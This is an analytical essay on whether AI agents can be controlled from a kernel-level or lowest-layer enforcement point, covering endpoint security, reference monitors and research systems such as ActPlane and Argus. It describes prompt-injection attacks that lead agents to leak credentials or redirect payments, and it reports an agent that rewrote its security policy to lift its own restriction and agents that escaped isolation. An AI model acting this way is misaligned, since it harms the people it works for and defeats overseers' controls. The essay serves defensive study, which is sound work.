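# Whether AI agents that run across clouds, tenants and vendors can be controlled from one lowest layer

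## What a lowest-layer enforcement point would have to do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software, called the harness, carries them out. The model produces only text. The harness passes information to the model, reads the chosen action from its text and executes that action, usually as a tool call, which is a structured request to read a file, run a command or place an order. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards agency, uses a similar definition and limits its scope to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves. Such a change, for example a payment, a deleted file or a leaked document, is an effect.

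On a single computer, the obvious place to control an AI agent is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs go through to reach files, the network and other programs. Security products for laptops and servers hook into the kernel to watch programs and block some of what they do, without needing the programs' cooperation. It is less clear whether anything can do the same for an agent that works across several companies' machines, because no single kernel handles all of its actions.

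In September 2026 the security company CrowdStrike (2026) launched a product for controlling agents and described the endpoint, meaning the laptop or server itself, as "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility". SiliconANGLE (2026) traced the company's strategy to a belief that AI actions often ultimately execute on a device. The word "often" matters, because the claim is plausible for a coding agent that edits files on a developer's laptop but much less so for an agent whose decisive step happens on a bank's server. In the same announcement, CrowdStrike also promises a separate gateway for traffic to models and online services, which suggests that it does not mean to rely on the endpoint alone.

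On one machine, the lowest layer is whatever everything else there depends on. In a cloud, that is no longer the kernel. A hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, each with its own kernel, so a customer may run the kernel while the cloud company runs the layer underneath. The customer's separated share of a cloud or online service is called its tenant. Two machines at different companies have no common software beneath them, though they may share a make of chip, a network, or a service that both consult. One machine can also send another an attestation, a signed report from its hardware stating which software it loaded. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, gives the example of a bank's system that transacts only with systems known to be in a good state.

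### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such a layer comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer and write their own programs on it. Earlier defences kept outsiders out, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and might subvert the operating system.

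An agent is in much the same position. It works with a valid login and runs commands that nobody reviewed beforehand. The defence does not depend on why the agent misbehaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as untrusted whether the cause is planted instructions, an error or a misaligned objective.

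Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor. Picture a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, device or other program, where each cell lists what that user or program may do. The monitor compares every attempted access with the table. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

- nobody can tamper with it;
- every access invokes it;
- it is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

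Anderson reasoned that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. The mechanism also has to be small enough that someone can establish that it works correctly in all cases. Break-in tests can't establish this, because a failed break-in shows only that the testers didn't find a flaw.

The study applied this to the Honeywell HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register acted as a limited monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote data by calling the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check switched off. The operating system did not qualify as a monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

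Today's agents repeat the pattern. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with 116 protective and organising mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found no counterpart for 65 of them. Its thirteen experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI showed that access checks sit inside individual tools, so an agent can use the command shell to make a file write that the file tool refuses. Rules written into the model's prompt, a common safeguard, meet none of Anderson's three requirements.

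*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states complete mediation as a general design principle: every access must be checked. The paper draws two consequences that matter a great deal for work spread over many machines. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and designers should distrust any speed gained by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. An agent that obtains an access token at nine in the morning and still uses it at four in the afternoon is relying on a check made seven hours earlier.

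Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor depends on something else to identify users, protect communications and keep the hardware working. Anderson also observed that networked computers accepted each other's messages on the "questionable basis" that the sender was secure, that one captured machine might compromise all the others, and that nobody knew the size of the problem. The classical concept therefore largely leaves out the problems that agents raise when they move between systems.

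*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a reference monitor to consist of several enforcement points, such as network proxies and tool gateways, provided that together they check every security-relevant action before it executes and that nothing can bypass them. A single lowest layer is therefore not strictly necessary. But this condition is hard to meet when the enforcement points belong to different companies, because no one company can inspect them all and confirm that there are no gaps.

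### Refusing an action and discovering it afterwards

An enforcement point is a place where someone can refuse an action before it takes effect. Much of what vendors sell as control is detection, such as logs, alerts and reconstructions of events. Saltzer and Schroeder compared detection to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still take the papers, but the owner will see the damage and know they were taken. This helps if the owner can then make the papers useless, as an army can by changing a plan it knows the enemy has read.

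Many effects of agents cannot be undone. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), discussed a news report of an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. With a perfect log, the gym could have seen what had happened, but the customer would still have lost their place. That customer was a stranger to the user, and the user's own security software did not protect the gym's system.

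Records still matter, and keeping them is sometimes a legal duty. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The lender had to be able to reconstruct, from a single case number, which factors had led to an applicant's outcome. It had logs of the agents' tool calls, but nobody could match them to cases. Internal audit found this fault after adversarial testing had missed it. Logs also need protection from the agents they describe. Li and colleagues found that agents write their own audit records, and that all three coding agents they tested would load a forged entry when resuming a session and treat it as a message from the user.

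Blocking an unsafe action can leave the agent's task unfinished. If an enforcement point blocks a wrong payment, it prevents a loss, but the agent still hasn't bought the goods. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports results in which enforcement stopped up to 94 percent of individually unsafe actions, while the share of tasks that agents finished both safely and correctly stayed below 5 percent in most settings.

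### Five tests

Anderson's requirements, together with the difference between refusal and detection, yield five tests for any proposed layer: coverage, tamper resistance, sight, timing and authority.

An enforcement layer has full coverage if every action that can cause an effect goes through it, including by routes its designers overlooked. Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but let the network command `ping` run without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that `ping` triggers. Lower layers usually have better coverage. *Kairos* (2026), a design for confining agents, puts its monitor where data enters and leaves the host, because a monitor at the level of tool calls receives only the actions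 that the agent declares. But coverage has to extend to the whole run, and a kernel that covers everything on a laptop does not cover a payment made on another system.

Tamper resistance means that the agent cannot alter, disable or get round the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson's limit on size also applies here, and is a reason not to use a second language model as the guard. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) considers a guard that correctly denies unauthorised access 99 percent of the time. An attacker can search for the remaining 1 percent, and nobody can prove in advance that the model will always enforce the policy.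 When a run crosses company lines, the administrator of a remote machine may also have altered the check there without anyone else knowing.

Sight is the ability to tell what an action means from the information available at that layer. Low layers record bytes, files and connections, and the distance between those records and their meaning is called the semantic gap. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitored agent will keep to its contract whatever actions the model proposes. The proof assumes that the monitor intercepts every effect and that the system closes the semantic gap by correctly translating raw activity into events such as "pay this supplier". If the translation is wrong, money can go to the wrong place even though the theorem holds. Sight tends to conflict with coverage, because the layers that intercept the most actions usually have the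 least information about what those actions mean. This conflict looks like the central difficulty for any lowest layer.

To pass the timing test, a check must act before the effect, but it need not act when the request is made. A monitor often cannot determine at that point whether the request is legitimate, so *Kairos* delays the decision until the last moment when the effect can still be reversed. The system holds the effect in a staging area while the agent continues with provisional results. If the monitor then refuses, it has to inform the agent, which would otherwise continue as though the action had happened. The method works as long as the operator controls the staging area. Once a message has been sent to another company, only that company can hold back its effects.

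The last test is authority, meaning whether the owner of the check has the right to refuse the action. This question hardly arose for Anderson, because the military security system supplied the rules. Between companies, the owner may be able to stop an action without having the right to do so. A cloud company can halt a customer's virtual machine, but it has no standing to decide whether that customer is paying too much for machine parts. Guda and colleagues note that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the human overseers of high-risk systems to have real authority to halt them. They also note that once one agent delegates to another, the audit trail may no longer show who made the decision. Saltzer and Schroeder warned more generally that a mechanism serving all users has to satisfy every one of them, which is presumably harder than satisfying a few. A universal layer for agents would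 have to satisfy competing companies in countries that may not trust each other.

### An example run

Suppose an employee of a manufacturer asks a purchasing agent to reorder bearings from an approved supplier for no more than €5,000. The agent starts on the employee's laptop and calls a model at an AI company. Its orchestrator, the part of the harness that divides up the job and tracks it, runs in the manufacturer's cloud tenant. The orchestrator delegates the order to an agent that the supplier hosts in a different cloud, receives an invoice, and instructs the manufacturer's bank to pay. Each step that moves the work to a new machine or a new owner is a hop.

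| Hop | Who owns the kernel | Credentials in use | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | Employer | Employee's login, from the employer | Employer |
| Model call | AI company, or a cloud company it rents from | Access key, from the AI company | AI company; the employer can keep what it sent and received |
| Orchestrator in the employer's tenant | Employer, if it rents a whole virtual machine; otherwise the cloud company. The hypervisor is the cloud company's either way | Service account, which the employer sets up | Employer for activity in its tenant; cloud company for the machines beneath |
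| Supplier's agent in a second cloud | Supplier or its cloud company | Token from the supplier to get in; the supplier's own credentials after that | Supplier and its cloud company |
| Payment | Bank | Payment credentials, from the bank to the employer | Bank; the employer receives a confirmation |

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) lists cloud operators, model providers, agent providers, tool providers and users as separate parties to a cloud-hosted agent, and notes that one party rarely controls all the components.

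The employer certainly owns one kernel in the table and perhaps a second. Its credentials extend its control as far as the bank, since it can cancel its service account or ask the bank to block the payment credentials. How useful that control is depends on the limits attached to the credentials. In the credit deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, agents ran by default under service accounts with far more permissions than any one task required, because the company's identity system had no procedure for granting narrower ones.

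Suppose someone has planted an instruction in a document that the supplier's agent reads, and the invoice comes back with a different bank account number. The laptop has done nothing unusual, and the orchestrator's service account and the supplier's token are both valid. The bank receives a correctly authenticated order from a known customer to pay €4,800 into an existing account.

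## How endpoint security uses the kernel

The employer has more control over the employee's laptop than over any other hop in the purchasing agent's run. The employer owns the laptop, so it can install an endpoint sensor, a security program that usually hooks into the kernel. The industry calls these products endpoint detection and response (EDR).

Ordinary applications, including an agent's harness, run in user mode, where the processor confines each one to its own memory. To open a file or start another program, an application has to send the kernel a request called a system call. The kernel runs in kernel mode, with access to the whole machine. A driver is software that the kernel loads into itself, often to operate hardware, and it gains the same access. Security vendors write drivers to intercept system activity.

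### From system call to verdict

On Windows, the sensor's driver registers a callback, a routine that the kernel runs whenever a certain kind of event occurs. Microsoft's reference page *PsSetCreateProcessNotifyRoutineEx2* describes how to register a callback for new processes, which are running copies of programs. Windows limits how many of these callbacks can be registered.

To monitor files, vendors use a filter driver, which is notified when a program creates, changes or deletes a file. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security products often use one to scan each new file saved to disk. Filter drivers also report activity on named pipes, the channels programs use to pass data to each other.

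Linux has security-module hooks, which are points in the kernel's code where a security check can run before an operation goes ahead. A vendor can attach its own checks to them with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel after the kernel has checked that they are safe. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*, privileged users can use such programs to set access rules and keep audit records for the whole system. Its example attaches a program to the hook for changing the permissions on a region of memory, which malware may do to make its own data executable. Researchers have since applied kernel hooks of this kind to AI agents.

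Suppose the purchasing agent, still on the employee's Windows laptop, reads a web page with a planted instruction, and the model chooses a shell command that would upload a file of saved passwords. The event passes through these steps:

1. The harness makes a system call to start the shell.
2. The kernel creates the new process and its first thread, the sequence of instructions that will run. Before the thread starts, as Microsoft's *CreateProcessNotifyEx routine* specifies, the kernel calls the sensor's routine and gives it details of the process.
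3. The sensor relates the event to its record of recent activity on the machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this record as a graph that each sensor stores locally.
4. The sensor compares the event and its context with detection rules. Some come built into the sensor, and CrowdStrike sends others from its cloud as files of text patterns.
5. If a rule calls for a block, the driver writes an error code into the data that Windows gave it, and the attempt to start the process fails. Otherwise the thread begins to run.

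This stops the shell before it executes any instructions. If no rule matches the command, the sensor can still intervene when the shell opens the password file or connects to the network. Some events, however, are reported too late to block. WinProgger's *Process vigilance via PsSetCreateProcessNotifyRoutineEx* points out that Windows also calls the routine when a process ends, but the driver can't stop it from ending.

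Sensors also collect events from Windows' general logging system. The security company Elastic warns that malware can easily tamper with logging that happens inside its own process. Records that the kernel produces are safer, because the malware would first have to cross from user mode into kernel mode.

When a process starts, the kernel also gives the driver the identifier of its parent, as Microsoft's *PCREATE_PROCESS_NOTIFY_ROUTINE callback function (ntddk.h)* documents. The sensor links parents to children to build a tree of everything running on the machine. Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, illustrated how this helps to the technology news site VentureBeat, using a user called Louis. In most default logs, a browser opened by Louis looks the same as one opened by an agent on his behalf. In the process tree, his browser descends from his desktop, while the agent's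 descends from an application such as Claude Cowork or ChatGPT.

The process tree is good evidence of which program started another, but not proof. WinProgger notes that since Windows Vista, a program can name a different process as the parent of the one it starts. Windows does this when a user approves a request for administrator rights, so that the tree still shows which program made the request. A sensor that relies only on the recorded parent could therefore attribute an agent's browser to the wrong program.

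### Why vendors wanted the kernel, and what it cost

Microsoft gives several reasons why security companies, itself included, put drivers in the kernel. A driver can observe the whole system and block an operation in progress. It can load early in startup, before malware that hides there. CrowdStrike has a separate driver for this, which Windows starts before most other software. A driver is also hard to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights, and it can handle heavy network traffic faster than software outside the kernel.

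These advantages roughly match two of Anderson's requirements, complete coverage and tamper resistance. Kernel sensors do badly on the third, small size. When an ordinary application fails, the operating system closes it and the user can restart it. Kernel code has no such protection, so one serious error can stop the whole computer.

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor crashed 8.5 million Windows PCs and servers around the world, according to *Microsoft’s new Windows Resiliency Initiative aims to avoid another CrowdStrike incident* (Warren, 2024).

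The fault had been in the sensor since February. CrowdStrike had introduced a new type of rule for detecting attacks through named pipes and similar channels. The definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. At first this did no harm, because every rule of the new type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

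One of two rules that CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported an event of the relevant kind, the sensor looked for a 21st value, read memory past the end of its list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the rule because the tool was also written for 21 inputs. The company's automated tests had missed the mismatch because all twelve test cases used a wildcard in that field.

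By 29 July, about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online. The company added the missing check on the list's length, began releasing such rules in stages, and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

The faulty CrowdStrike file changed what a driver did in kernel mode, so it had the consequences of a code change, although CrowdStrike emphasises that the file was configuration data, not code. Microsoft's certification programme tests each new version of the sensor with the rule files that exist at that time, but rules CrowdStrike writes later reach customers' machines without going through certification. CrowdStrike does this so that the sensor can respond quickly to new attacks. As a result, nobody can analyse the mechanism once and rely on the result. Any lowest layer that all agents depended on would carry a similar risk, since a bad update could stop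 all of them together.

### Microsoft's plan to move vendors out of the kernel

After the outage, Microsoft advised keeping only a minimal sensor in the kernel, for collecting data and blocking, and moving the rest into user mode. Reading rule files, the step that failed in July, would then happen in user mode, where a crash ends one program but leaves the machine running.

Microsoft met security vendors in September 2024 and launched its Windows Resiliency Initiative two months later. According to Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, the initiative requires vendors to roll out updates gradually and gives them new Windows features for building security products outside the kernel. Some vendors were cautious. ESET told Dark Reading that it supported the change if it measurably improved stability. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that selected vendors would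 receive a private preview of the new platform in July 2025.

The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* explains that security products can now run in user mode and use Windows interfaces to receive and block events. The first release covers areas such as files, processes and the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings). Windows has mechanisms to restore the system if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

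Interception still takes place in the kernel. Elastic Security Labs' *Windows Endpoint Security Platform* identifies the component as `wesp.sys`, a driver that is part of Windows. Microsoft's code now intercepts the event, and the vendor's code decides how to respond from outside the kernel, where it is safer to run. This is closer to Anderson's design because many products can share one mechanism that a single company maintains. It also gives Microsoft, which sells its own security product, more influence over what its competitors can observe and block.

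Vendors have only started to adopt the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release their first products on it in the last quarter of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview of Microsoft Defender should follow in the first quarter of 2027. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI expect to be ready by mid-2027. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" the protection Falcon already provides from the kernel, which suggests that Falcon will keep its own driver for now.

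Microsoft is also adding a feature, Microsoft Execution Containers, which it presents as a way for companies to govern agents on Windows (Noureen, 2026, *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*).

### CrowdStrike's case for the endpoint

CrowdStrike argues that AI agents should be controlled through the same sensors that were built to catch human intruders. In March 2026, it called the endpoint the "epicenter" of AI security because agents run commands, change files and read sensitive data there (CrowdStrike, 2026). It had counted more than 1,800 different AI applications on its customers' devices, in nearly 160 million installed instances. For each application, the sensor records commands, scripts, file activity and network connections. In September, CrowdStrike went further and called the endpoint "the control point for AI agent security", as the endpoint had been for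 stopping human attackers.

Zaitsev, who has given the fullest version of the reasoning, told VentureBeat (2026) that deception is an inherent property of language, so no analysis of an agent's words can settle what it intends. "Observing actual kinetic actions is a structured, solvable problem," he said. "Intent is not." By kinetic actions he means what the agent does on the machine, such as changing a file or opening a connection. In TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has A Defense*, he adds that a hijacked or mistaken agent's intent to contact an untrusted server does little harm unless something lets the connection go ahead. He says EDR can track such actions conclusively and prevent them before they execute.

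The first half of this is persuasive, because a defence that ignores motives works whatever the reason an agent misbehaves. CJ Moses takes a similar view. He is the chief information security officer of Amazon, the first company to help CrowdStrike design its new agent product. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that he wants enforcement "at the infrastructure layer, not in the agent's reasoning".

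The second half is overstated, because a complete record of an action may not show whether anyone should have stopped it. VentureBeat describes an incident that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, disclosed in March. An AI agent belonging to the head of a Fortune 50 company lacked the permissions to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. Every identity check passed, and the company found the change by accident. VentureBeat judged that CrowdStrike's sensor could have recorded the change to a policy file, but the company had no dedicated rule for agents that alter their own restrictions. To stop the agent, someone would have had to decide in advance that such a change was forbidden.

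CrowdStrike also still tries to judge intent. In September it announced a service in which human analysts "assess intent" and separate legitimate agent behaviour from malicious activity. Falcon Guardian, the product it launched the same day, also links the user's prompt and the agent's tool calls to the resulting events on the machine. These additions make sense, but they bring back some of the interpretation that Zaitsev's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

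Guardian can list the agents on a company's Windows and macOS machines, block unauthorised ones, and detect attacks while an agent runs. Columbus describes two staged demonstrations in which CrowdStrike showed this detection. In the first, a coding agent followed a link to a GitHub discussion page, where a hidden instruction told it to send out its user's cloud credentials, and the sensor blocked the transfer. In the second, the agent installed a plugin that stole credentials every time the agent used a tool. CrowdStrike said its sensor caught this theft too. A product that checked only prompts would have missed it, because the model had not been manipulated. Both cases suit endpoint security because the theft was an unusual action on a machine with a sensor. A vendor's own demonstrations also can't show how often the product would miss less obvious thefts.

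CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, said at the launch that a Fortune 500 customer had switched on the discovery feature in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents active on its endpoints, although it had approved only 300. They included the coding tools Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro. The numbers are CrowdStrike's own, and the company would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without the IT department's knowledge. The total also depends on what counts as one agent. If every installed copy counts separately, 6,000 developers with three tools each would add up to 18,000.

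Even so, endpoint security is probably best at discovering agents. A sensor can find an unregistered agent because the agent has to start a process, like any other program. Andrew Obadiaru, the security chief of the testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that companies should first identify their agents and work out what each one has permission to do.

This approach depends on the action taking place on a machine that has the sensor installed. CrowdStrike acknowledged in its March announcement that agents also work in online services and in the cloud. Kurtz says the same logic applies to cloud workloads, which is fair where the customer rents a whole virtual machine and can install a sensor on it. The logic doesn't apply to a service whose owner controls the kernel and has no reason to install a customer's security software.

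In the bearings order, the employer could therefore have no sensor on the supplier's system or at the bank. The employer's last chance to block the payment is when the orchestrator connects to the bank, which the orchestrator also does for every genuine invoice.

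## What kernel monitoring can and cannot tell about an agent

A similar problem arises on a single laptop owned by the employer, where one kernel handles everything. The kernel's records are hard to fake, but because of the semantic gap, they don't directly show the payments, orders and leaks that the employer worries about.

Suppose the employee asks an agent to send a report to a client. On Linux, the agent's program makes roughly these system calls:

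1. `openat` opens the file that holds the report.
2. `read` copies its contents into the program's memory.
3. `socket` creates one end of a network connection.
4. `connect` links it to a server at a numerical address.
5. `write` hands over the contents, which the program has already encrypted.

If the agent follows a planted instruction to send the report to a stranger, it makes the same five calls in the same order, and only the address in the fourth differs. Nothing in the kernel shows which address belongs to the client. The employer can supply a list of approved addresses, which works when the recipients are few and rarely change. The list fails when the client and the stranger use the same file-sharing service. With email, the address in the fourth call is the same too, because both messages go to the employer's own mail server and the recipient's name is inside the encrypted data.

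### Joining the model's traffic to kernel events

Because of this gap, monitoring inside the agent's software can fail too. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of an agent that reads a malicious web page while tidying up code and inserts a backdoor. A monitor inside the agent's software would report that the tool for running scripts had succeeded. A kernel monitor would report that a shell had written to a file, and neither report would show that anything had gone wrong.

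AgentSight records both the messages between an agent and its model and the agent's actions on the system. It uses eBPF to attach probes to the encryption library that the agent's program calls, where it can copy the messages in readable form. Other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight then links each model response to the events it probably caused, based on whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a fraction of a second of the response, and whether a file name, address or command in the response reappears in the system call. A second language model is used to check the combined record for whether the behaviour fits the task.

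In one trial, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second model rated them as a probable attack. In two other trials, AgentSight found an agent stuck repeating a failed web search and a team of six agents delaying each other by locking files. On three programming tasks, monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9 percent on average.

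Three trials can't show how often AgentSight would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. AgentSight also only observes attacks and doesn't block them. The second model analyzes events after they happen, so the account list would already have been stolen by the time anyone read the warning.

### Compiling policies into kernel checks

Three of the same researchers later helped build a system that can refuse actions, described in *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). To learn what people want agents to do or avoid, the team first collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. They extracted 1,361 policies and sorted them by what a program would have to examine to enforce them.

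| What a check has to examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables to another |
| A single event | 29% | Never push code directly to the main branch |
| Several events, or the movement of data between them | 16% | Run all the tests before committing code |

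ActPlane handles the last two groups, which make up 45 percent of the policies. Even these rarely specify exactly what to check. For example, a kernel cannot check "Run all the tests" until someone works out which command runs the tests in that project. Only about a quarter of the policies that concern something a computer can observe named all the commands and files they referred to.

ActPlane therefore has a language model write the detailed rule, because an agent working on the project can find out what the policy refers to. For the testing policy, the rule might block `git commit` unless `go test` has finished without errors since the source code last changed. A compiler turns the rule into settings for an eBPF program in the kernel. ActPlane tracks data with labels. For example, a process that reads a password file gets a label that spreads to the files it writes and the processes it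 starts, and a rule can stop any process with that label from making network connections. The agent can add rules for itself while it works, but it can't weaken rules that the user or operator loaded before it started.

The researchers tested ActPlane on 190 recorded coding tasks, 114 of which led up to a violation. Some violations were direct tool calls, some happened inside a script the agent had written earlier, and the rest were hidden in a file that looked harmless. ActPlane produced the right outcome in 86 of the 114. Three defences that examined prompts or tool calls did so in between 38 and 44, and in almost none of the cases where the violation was hidden in a file. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 tasks that broke no rule.

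When the same kernel program returned a generic error instead of explaining its refusal, it detected nearly as many violations, but the number of correct outcomes fell from 86 to 27. An agent that doesn't know why an action failed tends not to correct its course.

A second test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that involved harmful actions such as leaking passwords, altering financial records or wiping system settings. Before each task, a model read the description and wrote rules for it. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74 percent. It also intervened in about 40 of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without it, or 16 percent.

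In some of the 28 failures, the harm was in a chat message. In others, it was in the text of a file, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. In the rest, the agent changed data inside a separate service, such as a database, by a route the kernel hooks didn't cover. This last group matters most for agents that do business through online services.

The 74 percent figure probably overstates how well ActPlane defends against planted instructions. In these tasks the harmful request was in the task description, where the model that wrote the rules could read it. An instruction hidden in a supplier's document would appear only after the rules were in place. General rules might still catch it, but the test doesn't show how often.

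### What the checks cost, and what they miss

ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9 percent with 32 rules loaded. Compiling the Linux kernel, a job that constantly opens files and starts processes, took 6.5 percent longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4 percent longer with 100. No rule fired during these measurements.

In *ContractWarden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured much higher overheads for ActPlane when they tested it against their own system. On programs that did little except open and read files, ActPlane added 33 to 61 percent to the running time in a virtual machine and 137 to 179 percent on a physical machine. The two sets of results are compatible because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, so the checks add a much smaller percentage to its running time than to that of a program that only reads files.

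They also found a gap in ActPlane's coverage. ActPlane checks a network connection only when a program opens it, so an agent could connect to a server, read a secret file, and then send the secret over the existing connection. ContractWarden checks again when the agent sends data.

ContractWarden's rules are simpler than ActPlane's. For each listed file, a person chooses whether the agent may use it freely, may not touch it, or may read it but not send anything over the network afterwards. A model can suggest these choices, but a person must confirm them, and the agent can't start until the rules are in place. The last restriction spreads through files and several kinds of connection between programs, so the agent can't escape it by handing the data to another process. All 570 runs, covering 19 security properties, gave the required result. However, the researchers chose those properties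 to match ContractWarden's own aims, so the runs provide little evidence about attacks they didn't think of.

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses restrictions on agents in formal logic. Under one rule, an agent that has read a sensitive file may never again write to an outbound connection. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, tests whether a configuration obeys broader principles, such as that a downloaded script never has more permissions than the agent running it. A compiler then translates each permission into system calls. For example, `sendfile`, which copies a file straight into a network connection, requires permission to read the file and to write to the connection.

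ClawLess enforces these rules with eBPF and a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles most of the agent's system calls so that fewer reach the real kernel. The paper describes the design but gives no test tasks or measurements. The solver also can't check whether someone has marked the right files as sensitive.

Neither system solves the problem of letting the agent send the report to the client but to no one else. ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations, so if the employee marks the report as readable but not sendable, the agent can't send it to the client. If she allows free use, the agent can send it to anyone. ClawLess's example rule has the same effect. Both systems can prevent a leak without interpreting the action, but only by also stopping the agent from doing its task.

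### Checking actions against the user's request

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system designed to stop agents from acting on instructions planted in web pages, files and search results. Argus is meant to still let an agent send a report to the right person, and it treats the user's own request as the only source of permission.

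Argus works in these steps:

1. It copies the agent's messages to the model before encryption and picks out the user's request. It accepts text as the request only if the same text arrived through the keyboard, the command line or another channel that the operator has approved.
2. A language model lists the files and servers that the request names, and what the user wants done with each. Argus discards anything that doesn't match the user's actual words.
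3. The kernel lets the agent work freely in its own folder, but holds any action that could do damage elsewhere, such as sending data or deleting a file that existed before the session.
4. If the request or the operator's settings clearly permit the action, it goes ahead. Otherwise a second language model compares it with the request and must be at least 70 percent confident to approve it.
5. If Argus refuses, it kills only the process that attempted the action. The agent learns that its command failed and can try another way.

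The researchers built 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones in which agents ran real shell commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. A program separate from Argus checked whether the attack had left evidence, such as a particular file.

| Model running the agent | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Harmless scenarios with a false alarm |
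|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

On average, 74.1 percent of attacks failed when Argus was running. This figure includes attacks that the agent's own model refused to carry out, and those refusals account for most of the failed attacks with Claude Opus 4.7. The attack success rate fell by an average of 28.6 percentage points, which is a better measure of what Argus adds. Agents still completed nearly all their ordinary tasks.

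Argus did best when an attack involved conspicuous behaviour such as running an unfamiliar command or sending credentials to a strange server. Because of the semantic gap, it did worst when the attack consisted of file reads, searches and web requests like those the task required. In those scenarios, between 20 and 47 percent of attacks failed for every model except Claude Opus 4.7.

If the employee's request gives the address of the client's server, Argus can approve that address and hold connections to any other. If she writes only "send it to the client", the agent has to look up the address, perhaps in a document an attacker has edited. The second model then has to decide whether to allow the connection, but it has no record of who the client is either. Kashyap and colleagues don't assume this model is always right, so Argus can't meet Anderson's requirement of complete analysis.

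The only delay the paper reports is the 21 milliseconds Argus takes to attach to an agent. It doesn't report how long actions wait while the second model decides, and that wait could matter more in practice.

### OpenShell, a product that confines agents

Companies can already use a simpler kind of kernel control. NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source program that runs an agent inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, without changing the agent's code. It relies on two established Linux features. Landlock limits a process to listed files and folders, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls.

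According to NVIDIA, seccomp blocks system calls that would let the agent take on another user's identity, and OpenShell won't create a sandbox that runs as root, the account with full administrator rights. NVIDIA's documentation also says that neither the agent nor its user can change the file rules while the sandbox is running, but that the operator can update the network rules at any time and control which model providers receive the agent's prompts.

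A planted instruction can't bypass these controls by persuading the model. If the rules don't list the folder with the employee's saved passwords, the agent can't open it, whatever justification the model produces. Many useful protections can work this way, without interpreting what the agent is trying to do.

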